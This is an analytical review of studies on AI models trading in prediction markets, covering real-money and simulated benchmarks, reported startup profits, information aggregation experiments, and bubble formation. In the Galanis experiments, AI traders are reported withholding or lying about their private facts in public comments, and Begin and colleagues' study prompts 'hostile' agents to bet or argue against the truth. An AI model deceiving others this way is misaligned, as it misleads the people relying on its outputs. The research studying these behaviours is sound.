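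### Six models with $10,000 each

In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues gave each of six models a Kalshi account with $10,000 of real money and let it trade from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own holdings and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could then search the web, keep notes and place orders, and nobody overrode its decisions. Code outside the model blocked any order that exceeded the account's available funds or would put more than 15% of the account into one market.

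From February 9, the same models also traded with real money on Polymarket. The table ranks them by their Kalshi results. "Bets won" covers only the positions they held until settlement.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Kalshi bets won | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.85% | 18 |
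| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0 |

Every model lost money on Kalshi, and none made any on Polymarket. A model's win rate is a poor guide to its returns. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets but had a return of -1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and almost broke even. The win rate needed to make a profit depends on the price of the bets. A trader who buys at 80 cents has to win more than 80% of the time, while one who buys at 8 cents has to win only a little more than 8% of the time.

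Training a model to predict outcomes more accurately can make it a worse trader. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment from *The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025) in which training for accuracy improved an agent's predictions but worsened its returns, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

Zhang and colleagues write that their Kalshi test worked largely as a weather-forecasting benchmark. They let the models trade only 29 series of contracts, chosen in advance to cover seven topics. Five of the series were about the weather, but weather bets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, probably because temperature contracts settle so often. Other traders in these markets can use specialised weather forecasts, while the models had a basic web search.

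Grok 4.20's account reached $11,554 on February 6 after 17 straight days of correct predictions, mostly about weather and finance. On the afternoon of February 11, it fell 9% in about five hours because several correlated bets lost at once. The 15% limit applied to each market separately, so it couldn't prevent a combined loss across related markets.

On Polymarket, where the models could search the whole exchange for contracts, the average loss was only 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been better at choosing markets than at trading a fixed list, or that Polymarket's prices were more favourable. A simpler explanation is that the models bet less. Returns were calculated on the whole account, so unused money lowered the percentage loss, and Grok 4.1 Fast ranked first without making any trades.

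The paper compares this 1.1% with an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks, but that figure doesn't fit its other results. The six Kalshi accounts were down by an average of 13.8% on February 14 and 24.0% on March 9, so they lost about 12% of their remaining value between those dates. For the four-week loss to reach 22.6%, nearly all of the 13.8% loss would have had to happen in the five days before February 14, but two of the accounts had been falling steadily since January. The gap between the platforms is still large, but smaller than the paper reports.

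Zhang and colleagues also had four newer models trade with simulated money for three days in March. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% on five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.11% and GLM-5 lost 4.09%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades there but gained 6.02% on Polymarket, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. These results show very little, because Zhang and colleagues think that chance alone could move a three-day return by 5% in either direction. Every simulated order also went through, whereas the exchanges often rejected the real-money models' orders because nobody was offering to trade at that price.

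Prediction Arena is good evidence that a general-purpose model from early 2026 with web search and a standard prompt could not make money on Kalshi's weather contracts. It is weaker evidence about other topics or about systems built specifically for forecasting. The six losses also aren't independent, because the models traded many of the same contracts in the same weeks. If one model failed to forecast a cold spell, the others probably did too.

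### Simulated trading

Simulations can cover many more markets than real trading because they need no capital. But they usually overstate a trader's returns, since simulated orders don't change prices or make other people withdraw their offers.

The largest study, *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026), recorded 38,666 Polymarket markets between February 6 and 12, 2026. Its results cover only the 5,097 markets that had settled and had both news articles and an order book. Seven models could bet on a market or skip it. They had to be more than 60% confident to bet, and they staked $10 multiplied by their confidence. The simulation bought shares from the recorded offers, starting with the cheapest.

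| Model | Bets won | Average confidence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 86% | +17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 86% | +6.2% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 87% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.5% | 84% | −11.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 86% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 84% | −17.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.6% | 81% | −25.2% |

MiMo's and Gemini's profits could be luck. They depend heavily on a few bets on unlikely events that paid more than ten times the stake. MiMo's average return per trade was 0.02 times the standard deviation of its returns. With at most about 5,100 trades, that average is at most about 1.4 standard errors above zero (0.02 × √5,100). By the same calculation, Gemini's is 0.7 standard errors above zero, and the losses of Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax are far too large to be chance.

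All seven models were overconfident, by 11 to 44 percentage points. But each did better when it staked more on its more confident bets than when it staked the same amount on every bet. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' confidence is somewhat informative about when they are right. Another possible explanation is that the high-confidence bets tend to be on expensive contracts, where a bettor has less to lose from overconfidence than on long shots.

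Returns also fell as the bets grew and used up the cheapest offers. MiMo's return held up until stakes of around $500 and then fell, while Gemini's fell at smaller stakes. The annual rates in the paper therefore can't be used to forecast income. MiMo's 17.6% return would become more than 4,000% a year only if the same opportunities came back every few days and could absorb ever larger bets.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), an earlier simulation, had 21 models each divide a portfolio among ten Polymarket markets for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. The models saw live prices and news. Four made money, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest return, 20.5%. The average return was −22%, and the worst was −57.6%.

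All 21 models made money when they did the same with American shares, gaining between 1.8% and 6.3%. They could only buy shares or hold cash, so any general rise in share prices would have helped all of them. A model's success in one market was almost unrelated to its success in the other. More capable models didn't do better on Polymarket. The correlation between a model's return there and its score on a popular chatbot ranking was −0.38, which is not quite statistically significant with 21 models.

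There were only ten markets, several on related subjects such as a recession and interest rates, so one surprise could bring a portfolio a large gain or loss. To check whether the models were just guessing, Yu and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each decision had taken effect days later. An eight-day delay cost about two percentage points on average on Polymarket. The models' reactions to news therefore probably made some money, but much less than the models lost in other ways.

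PredictionMarketBench is much smaller. Arora and Malpani replayed the order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026: one on the price of bitcoin, one on the temperature in New York and two on American football. Each trader started each event with $1,000.

| Trader | Contracts traded | Total result | Loss or gain per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |
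| Random trading | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| A fixed price rule | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3 cents |

GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that was already old, lost about 20 times as much as the random trader because it traded 25 times as much, even though its prompt included a warning that fees were high and an instruction to be conservative. Its loss per contract was slightly smaller. The fixed rule was to buy when a price fell unusually far below its recent average, and nearly all of its profit came from bitcoin. Four events are far too few to show that the rule works.

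None of these tests found reliable profits. In Prophet Arena, all five featured models also lost money on average under a simple betting rule. But many of the losses came from how the models traded as well as what they predicted.

### Fixed rules between the forecast and the order

Raven-Agent is an attempt to fix the trading without improving the forecasts. A language model estimates the probabilities, and ordinary code decides what to buy. The code

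- drops markets with little trading or unclear settlement rules,
- ranks the rest by expected monthly return and keeps the best four,
- stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount on each, and
- rejects orders that break limits on the size of one bet, the total for one event or the total at stake.

It also sells positions that have lost too much and stops opening new ones after a large overall loss. The model can't override any of this.

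Wang and colleagues tested the rules by calculating what each would have earned using the forecasts the system had made while trading on Polymarket.

| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looks cheap | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same trades, stakes proportional to the apparent advantage | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
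| $10 if the advantage is over five points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's filters and stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The second row is probably the most useful result. These forecasts did worse the more they differed from the price, so betting in proportion to the difference led to heavy losses. One would expect this if the largest disagreements were mostly the model's mistakes.

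One of the system's recommendations from March 2026 shows the warning signs. The contract was on whether crude oil would reach $100 a barrel by the end of the month. The market price implied a 65.4% chance, while the model's estimate was 18%. The model's output included the caveats that it had little outside news and that the oil price was known only to be above $70. The full Kelly stake on No would have been 72.5% of the bankroll, and a quarter of that was 18.1%. Oil trades all day in large financial markets, so the model was more likely than the traders to have missed something that explained the 47-point gap.

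The profit in the last row is much less convincing than the loss in the second. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Even the forecasts that passed the filters scored 0.258, and betting $10 on each of them lost money, so the profit depends on which of the 42 trades got larger stakes. Wang and colleagues show that removing any one trade still leaves a return of at least 12.7%, so no single trade is responsible. But the system often bet against dramatic events, and if such bets tend to win or lose together, the interval is too narrow.

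A larger test included 90 trades from an earlier version. With equal stakes, the 132 trades returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. In live trading, Raven-Agent had made $53.92 on 20 predictions. These results are enough to justify testing the same rules on new trades, and in the meantime the filters protect against blunders with little downside.

### The reported profits

FutureSearch, a forecasting startup, has made 6% since June 2026 on a Kalshi portfolio that started at $100,000, according to the Hindustan Times. A founder at Preseen, another startup, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, which the newspaper calls the sixth-best return in the exchange's history.

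FutureSearch gained about $6,000, but it's hard to tell whether that reflects skill because the number and size of its bets aren't public. Suppose it had no skill and made 50 independent bets of $2,000 each at 50 cents. Its result would have a standard deviation of about $14,000, so a $6,000 gain could easily be luck. With 500 bets of $200 each, the standard deviation would be about $4,500.

The cost of running the AI also reduces any profit. Astral Codex Ten's author paid $8 in credits for one FutureSearch forecast, so $6,000 would buy 750. The company's own costs are presumably lower. The political scientist at Free Systems estimated that having Claude Opus 4.5 analyse all 675 active political contracts twice a day could cost thousands of dollars a month. He used cheaper models for most of the analysis and saved Opus for the 25 most promising contracts.

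In summer 2026, FutureSearch told Astral Codex Ten that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction, and that it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The claimed 25% is much higher than the 6%, though the two figures may cover different periods or portfolios.

The Preseen result is harder to attribute to luck. If all prices were fair and trading were free, any betting strategy would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance (35/1,940,000) of turning $35 into $1.94 million. If a million people had tried, about 18 could have succeeded by luck. Few people keep risking their winnings to reach such a large sum, and fees make the odds worse. So luck probably wasn't the whole explanation. It may still have contributed a lot, since nobody would have heard of the founder if he had lost his $35.

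In principle, a modest advantage would be enough to grow a trader's money 55,000-fold. In the Kelly example, a trader who correctly estimates a 70% chance at a price of 60 cents grows their money by about 2.2% per bet. At that rate, 55,000-fold growth takes around 500 bets in a row, or two or three a day for seven months.

### Forecasting, speed and human choice

It is unclear how much of this the AI did. The founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI made the money, which suggests a program that traded by itself. An October 2026 report in Hurriyet Daily News, which names him as Theo Summer, says he "used AI tools" to make it. That could also mean that he picked the bets himself and used AI for research. Neither account lists the trades or the markets.

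Human selection played a large part in a smaller, publicly documented case. In December 2025, the Free Systems author had several models debate whether the Trump administration would release more documents about Jeffrey Epstein by December 28. After the debate, Claude Sonnet put the probability at 18%, GPT-5.2 put it at 12%, and Grok put it much higher. The author bought No at about 50 cents and sold it above 80, for a profit of about 60%.

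But he had chosen this bet from among the agent's recommendations, partly because it matched his own view that Trump was not eager to release the documents. He had also skipped obvious errors, such as the one about the 2026 elections. As he writes, one trade proves nothing. Even a long series of such trades would measure the combined skill of the person and the agent.

There is some evidence that Preseen's AI forecasts well. Its bot had mixed results in the Metaculus Cup but beat all the humans in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. But Alexander thinks much of the profit came from speed and diligence. A skilled person might need several hours to find a wrong price and work out the right one, then manage to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week.

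This seems plausible, and it would explain how a bot that is no better than the best human forecasters could earn more than most of them. The Free Systems author likewise found his agent's analysis about as insightful as an ordinary person's, but the agent could cover thousands of contracts. Ordinary analysis may be enough to make money on contracts that nobody has looked at carefully.

Traders can make large profits on Kalshi without an AI forecaster. Mint's *Who is the mystery trader Kenobi?* profiles Edwin Dorsey, who used to run an investigative newsletter and made nearly $2 million on Kalshi in a year. Almost half of it came from one contract about Nvidia's chief executive. Dorsey had software to count how often Trump used certain words, but he based the Nvidia bet on photographs of a meeting and comments in television interviews.

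### Unseen losers

Nobody knows how many people have tried to make money this way and failed. Startups that sell forecasts have a reason to publicise their profits and keep quiet about their losses. Researchers publish the results of every model they test. In the four benchmarks above, 6 of the 35 accounts with full-length results made money, two in PolyBench and four in LiveTradeBench. The benchmarks used general-purpose models with simple prompts, so the success rate of specialised systems may be higher.

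*Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*, a Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint, reports Kalshi's figure of 2.9 unprofitable users for each profitable one over the previous month. Being ahead after a few months is therefore weak evidence of skill, since about one in four users was ahead over that month, whatever their methods.

The same article describes John Pederson, a former line cook who turned about $2,000 into $8,000 by betting on snowfall in Detroit, and then into $41,000 by betting on sports with a strategy he had developed with the help of AI. He then lost all $41,000 on a single bet that a celebrity would say a particular word on television. A bettor following the Kelly rule would never stake everything on a bet that could lose.

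### How far the profits can grow

Alexander asked the Preseen founder whether he could multiply his money by the same amount again in another seven months, which would make him worth more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left.

The arithmetic supports him. A 25% stake is about $9 when the balance is $35, which almost any market can absorb, but it is $485,000 when the balance is $1.94 million. In the July 2026 comparison of AI forecasts with Polymarket prices, half of the Polymarket contracts had less than about $10,400 in total trading. The simulated profits in PolyBench were already shrinking at stakes of less than $1,000.

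A large trader can move to busier markets, such as those on major sports or elections, where prices are harder to beat, or it can make many small bets. At an average profit of 5 cents per dollar bet, earning $1.94 million takes about $39 million in bets. That is a tiny share of Kalshi's total volume, but it would be hard to place in neglected markets without moving their prices. A percentage return on a small account is therefore weak evidence of what a fund could earn with the same AI.

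Competition should shrink the profits further. When two bots find the same wrong price, the faster one takes the best offer, and the remaining price is closer to correct. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, told Hurriyet Daily News that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate these markets, leaving little for ordinary investors without expensive tools. He has an interest in saying so, because he sells such a system. But if he is right, the average AI will have trouble making money too, because it will be trading mostly against other AIs.

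## When every trader is an AI, is the price reliable?

If AI traders trade mostly against each other, few of them will make money, but the price could still be accurate. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory markets, where researchers know the right answer and control what each trader knows. In these markets, AI traders have produced accurate prices when they only had to draw simple conclusions from each other's trades, but poor prices when they had to reason more deeply. Markets made up of copies of one small model have been no more accurate than a single copy.

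### When trading should reveal what everyone knows

Suppose three traders each know a different fact, and the three facts together settle a question. Each trade moves the price, and the other traders can infer from the move what the trader knew. In 2012, the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved that, under certain conditions, this continues until the price reaches the contract's true value. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) uses this theorem as the benchmark for markets of language models.

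The theorem applies to markets run by a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the LMSR. It holds for any starting price, and for traders who plan ahead as well as those who care mostly about their next trade. Its main condition is that the contract must be *separable*, which roughly means that the price can't get stuck. A contract X is not separable if there are some beliefs about the possible states of the world and some price v such that

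E[X | what trader i knows] = v for every trader i in every possible state,

even though the contract's true value differs from v in at least one of those states.

For example, a contract might pay 1 dollar if two coins land the same way up. One trader sees the first coin and another sees the second. Whatever they see, both think the chance of a payout is 50%. At a price of 50 cents, neither wants to trade, so the price never moves, even though together they know the answer. A contract that pays if both coins land heads is separable. Anyone who sees tails knows that it is worthless and sells.

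The theorem also assumes that traders start from the same beliefs and are fully rational, that each trader's strategy is the best reply to the others' (a Nash equilibrium), and that trading can go on indefinitely. In the version Galanis uses, the traders' combined information must settle the question completely, which is rarely true of real forecasting questions. Full rationality is the assumption most in doubt for language models, and his experiment tests it directly.

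### Three traders and four puzzles

In each of Galanis's markets, three AI traders with £1,000 each bet on whether a fictional company's profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on three facts, such as whether sales in country A will exceed 1 million, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false. The traders take turns trading with an LMSR for three, six or nine rounds. Every trader's prompt includes how the facts determine the answer and who knows which facts. It also lists how far various trades would move the price, so bad arithmetic is unlikely to explain the traders' mistakes.

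The experiment has four levels of difficulty. The last column shows the price after each trader's first turn if all of them reason correctly and move the price to what they believe.

| Level | Answer is Yes if | What each trader knows | Actual facts | Correct prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are true | one fact | all true | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | all three are true | one fact | only the third is false | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
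| Hard | all three are true | one fact | all true | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | exactly two are true | the other two traders' facts | all true | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

In the easy market, trader 1 knows that fact 1 is true. The answer is then Yes unless the other two facts are both false, which has a 25% chance, so trader 1 moves the price to 0.75. If fact 1 had been false, trader 1 would have moved it to 0.25. Trader 2 can therefore tell from the price that fact 1 is true. Trader 2 also knows that fact 2 is true, so it concludes that the answer is Yes and moves the price to 1.

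In the very hard market, trader 1 knows that facts 2 and 3 are true. If fact 1 is also true, there are three true facts and the answer is No. If fact 1 is false, there are exactly two and the answer is Yes. Trader 1 therefore sets the price at 0.50. Trader 2 faces the same uncertainty about fact 2 and leaves the price unchanged.

Trader 3 knows that facts 1 and 2 are true, and can work out whether fact 3 is true from trader 2's decision not to move the price. If fact 3 were false, trader 2 would have known this and would have needed to find out only whether fact 2 was true. If fact 2 had also been false, trader 1 would have known about two false facts and moved the price to 0. Since trader 1 didn't do that, trader 2 would have concluded that fact 2 was true, making exactly two true facts, and moved the price to 1. Trader 2 left it at 0.50, so fact 3 must be true and the answer is No.

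So trader 3 has to reason about what trader 2 would have inferred from what trader 1 would have done. This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but as far as he could tell from their notes, none recognised it while trading.

### Good prices for simple inferences

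The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. It used eight models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in twelve teams of three. Each of eight teams was made up of three copies of a single model. The median probability on the right answer was almost 1 in the easy and medium markets, 0.73 in the hard ones, and 0.50 in the very hard ones, which is no better than without trading.

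The averages are much worse than the medians because some final prices gave the wrong answer a probability close to 1. The mean squared error in the very hard markets reached 0.43, whereas a constant price of 0.50 would have given 0.25. Across all four levels, the mean squared error was 0.266 for the final prices and 0.274 for the starting prices, which the experimenter had set at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 without using any information. By this measure, the markets that went badly wrong lost nearly as much accuracy as the rest gained.

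The traders' profits show the same problem. In an LMSR market, traders as a group make money only if they leave the price closer to the truth than they found it. These traders lost an average of £46 each, whereas correct reasoning would have gained them £25 each. Only trader 3, who could watch both of the others before trading, made a profit on average.

One weakness of the design is that each level has only one set of facts, so the answer is always Yes in the hard markets and always No in the very hard ones. A team that leans towards Yes will look good in the hard markets without inferring anything, and bad in the very hard ones. This seems to have happened with the weakest teams, whose prices drifted towards 0.75 in both. The median of 0.73 in the hard markets may therefore partly reflect a bias towards Yes. The strongest teams' prices stayed near 0.50 in both, favouring neither answer.

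### Capability, comments and feedback

Galanis measured each model's capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from ten benchmarks. More capable teams had a significantly lower average error, but the error in the median market was no lower. The average fell mainly because these teams less often pushed the price to near certainty in the wrong direction. A trader earned about £14 more for each extra point on the index and about £11 less for each point added to its team's average, so a capable trader profits mainly from having weaker opponents.

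In half of the markets, the traders could also post public comments. The comments made no significant difference to accuracy, even though stating their facts should have made even the very hard markets easy. The experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small effect.

The likely reason is that the traders kept their information to themselves. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's fact, withheld it or lied about it. Withholding and lying were more common at the three harder levels, where sharing would have helped most, than at the easy one.

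The secrecy was not well planned, though. Traders revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market, even when the market was known to last nine rounds. A trader loses nothing by telling the truth on its last turn, but traders 1 and 2 revealed hardly any more on theirs. Telling the models to maximise their profit over the whole market, instead of the current round, had no significant effect on accuracy either.

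In another 1,728 markets, the prompt included a summary of what had happened in the first wave, for example that trader 3 usually earned the most. The summary did not improve accuracy, and it made the traders more secretive. This is a weak test of whether AI traders can learn from experience, because the summary didn't explain how to interpret a trade. The traders also read in it that public comments had no effect on accuracy, which gave them little reason to share. Traders who practised on many such puzzles and saw the answers might well improve.

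### Newer models and human subjects

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the right answer. For comparison, it includes the four January teams with the highest capability scores.

| Level | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
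| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models did better at every difficulty level except the hardest, where the main change was that fewer markets ended near the wrong answer and more ended near 0.50. Among all twelve January teams, 30.3% of the very hard markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer and 37.6% ended near 0.50. For the April teams, the figures were 10.4% and 66.0%.

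Even the 16.7% may include some lucky guesses. That is about 24 of 144 markets, and about 15 others ended near the wrong answer. If the traders had been guessing, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

A price near 0.50 does less damage than a confident mistake, but readers can't tell from it whether nobody knows the answer or the traders have all the necessary facts and failed to put them together. More capable models have come out since April, so the level at which AI traders fail may already be higher.

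Galanis compares the results with earlier experiments on human reasoning, although he did not run the same markets with people. In a 2001 experiment, Roberto Weber had people play a version of the hat puzzle. Nearly all behaved as theory predicts in the simplest case, but far fewer did when the puzzle took more steps. From a 2015 experiment, Terri Kneeland estimated that 93% of people were rational but only 22% could reason through four levels of what others would do. AI traders and people seem to fail at a similar depth, although the tasks and incentives were too different for a precise comparison.

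Human markets also fall short of what the theorem predicts. A 2021 analysis by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth, which Galanis cites, found that prices in 664 experimental markets with human traders reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of what individual traders knew privately. An all-AI market whose price doesn't reflect everything its traders know is therefore not obviously worse than a human one.

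### Copies of the same model

Each trader in these puzzles knows something that another trader doesn't. The ten Llama copies in Begin and colleagues' market had no private information. They all saw the same question and the same two possible answers, so trading could improve on a single copy only if their mistakes cancelled out.

The correlation between the errors of two copies of the same AI was 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies didn't make the markets more accurate. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone.

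Adding more copies of a model may make the market's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and another 30% of the time, for an average of 55%. If the market follows the majority of many copies, it will almost always be right on the first question and almost always wrong on the second, for an average of about 50%. A test built around common misconceptions, like this one, probably has many questions that the model usually gets wrong.

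The ten-copy market's shortfall against a single copy is within the margin of error, though Begin and colleagues describe the market as failing to match the single copy. They report 68.0% and 70.4% in two other runs.

The betting rule may also have made the price less reliable. A trader could buy only the answer it had picked, and only if its confidence was higher than the price. If the price was 80 cents and a trader estimated the chance at 60%, it did nothing, although it should have bet against that answer. The copies usually reported 90% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. With this rule and such overconfident traders, the price depended mostly on which answer had more money behind it. Traders that can bet in both directions and whose stated confidence matches their accuracy might produce better prices.

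### Mixing models, roles and randomness

Using different models lowers the correlation between their errors. Begin and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models of similar size. Copies of the same model had error correlations between 0.59 and 0.83, while pairs of different models averaged 0.40. By their estimate, a group of Llama and Qwen models is equivalent to about 2.3 independent forecasters instead of 1.4. But they don't report how accurate a mixed market was, so the benefit for prices is still only a prediction from the formula.

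Telling the ten Llama copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, worked almost as well. It lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, but the margins of error overlap.

Developers can also make each model's answers more random by raising a setting called temperature. Increasing it from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, to 61.9%.

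### The role of preference training

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers give the model pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjust it to make the preferred answer more likely. To isolate the effect, the researchers compared published versions of the same models from before and after direct preference optimisation, a common form of this training.

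| Model | Error correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation rose in all three cases. The Princeton figures are the least informative, because the first version was barely better than guessing and random answers are uncorrelated. The results for the two Tulu models are good evidence that this kind of training makes copies of a model more likely to fail together.

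These results are weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that markets of language models will become more uniform as the models become more aligned. The paper compares copies of one model at a time. If training only makes a model answer the same question the same way every time, its copies will agree more, but it need not become more similar to other companies' models. The larger Tulu model also gained ten percentage points in accuracy. A market operator would probably prefer the more accurate model, even if most of its copies were redundant.

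### Markets and debate with hostile traders

AI systems can also combine their answers by debating. In Begin and colleagues' version, each agent gives an answer with reasons, reads what the others wrote and then answers again. The researchers compared debate with the market when some of the ten agents were hostile, which means they were prompted to work out the truth and then bet or argue against it.

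| Honest agents | Hostile agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

Debate did better when at least half of the agents were honest, and the market did better when most were hostile. The intervals overlap in every row except the last, so the clearest result is that debate breaks down when nearly every agent is lying. Begin and colleagues think that misleading arguments spread faster than honest agents can correct them. Another likely reason is that the traders kept their winnings and losses from one question to the next. Traders who keep betting against the truth run out of money, but debaters can argue just as much after being wrong. The market's 59.6% accuracy is still too close to the 50% expected from a coin toss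 to be reliable.

The paper also reports that hostile traders can do less harm if they avoid expensive trades. In a market with eight hostile traders, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% when the program cancelled those traders' bets whenever the price of the correct answer was above 0.65. The researchers interpret this as the cost of overturning a strong consensus deterring hostile traders.

But the program needed to know the correct answer to apply this rule. It stopped the hostile traders when the correct answer's price was high but not when a wrong answer's price was high, so correct prices were more likely to last than incorrect ones. This would explain how a market with eight hostile traders out of ten could beat a single honest copy. Real attackers would not know the correct answer, so a fairer test would have them stop whenever either answer's price was high.

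### When AI traders create bubbles

Traders in all of these markets were paid according to the right answer. In many real markets, people can also make money by predicting what others will pay, and prices can then move far from an asset's value. Human traders regularly create such bubbles in laboratory experiments.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated one of these experiments with 15 language models. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05, or 60. The agents' forecasts determine the price:

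price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 193 if everyone forecasts 200, so high forecasts are nearly self-fulfilling. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price. An agent that keeps forecasting 60 while the others forecast 200 therefore earns nothing, even though 60 is the correct value.

In markets where all six agents used the same model, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and the small open model OLMO-Think created a bubble every time, with prices peaking at over 800 on average. Qwen3-32B created one in 40% of runs. The other seven models created no bubbles, but most of their agents made systematically biased forecasts. In the original experiment, people created bubbles in five of six markets.

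Saxena and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability cause bubbles because they can extrapolate a trend but can't work out the asset's value. Some evidence supports this. Qwen3-14B stopped creating bubbles when the researchers turned off its reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash apparently calculated the value from the start. But o3, a strong model for its time, created a bubble in all six runs, so general ability is a poor guide to how a model will behave in such a market.

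Mixing models made the outcome unpredictable. When six models traded together, about half of the 50 runs had a bubble, although only two of the models created bubbles on their own. Some bubbles formed only after 25 quiet periods.

A capable trader that maximises its own profit can make the price either more or less stable. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. The Gemini agent first forecast 60, then began predicting what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini also moved away from 60, but more slowly. It earned only 320 and dampened the swings.

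*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier experiment with more reassuring results. Language models traded an asset worth 14 for 30 periods, after which the experimenters redeemed it at that value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14. With GPT-3.5 and Grok-2, the price rose well above 14, but much less than it did in 19 comparable markets with human traders. One of three markets with a mixture of models had a noticeable bubble. The paper concluded that language models are generally more rational than human traders, but the newer results show that this depends on the model and the rules of the market.

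Prediction markets have some protection against bubbles, since a contract can't be worth more than 1 dollar and settlement eventually reveals its value. This protection is probably weakest for contracts that settle years from now, because a trader who plans to sell next week cares more about next week's price than about the eventual answer. None of these experiments used a contract of this kind, so it is unknown whether AI traders would create bubbles in one.

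### Wagers instead of trades

Many of these problems arise because traders have to react to each other's trades. In a wagering mechanism, each participant instead submits a forecast and a stake once, and the combined forecast is an average weighted by the stakes. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed a version for language models in which

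payout = w × (own score − benchmark − c × w)

where w is the model's stake, c is a constant that the operator chooses, and the benchmark depends only on the other models' forecasts and stakes. The score comes from a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by submitting what it really believes, whatever the others do.

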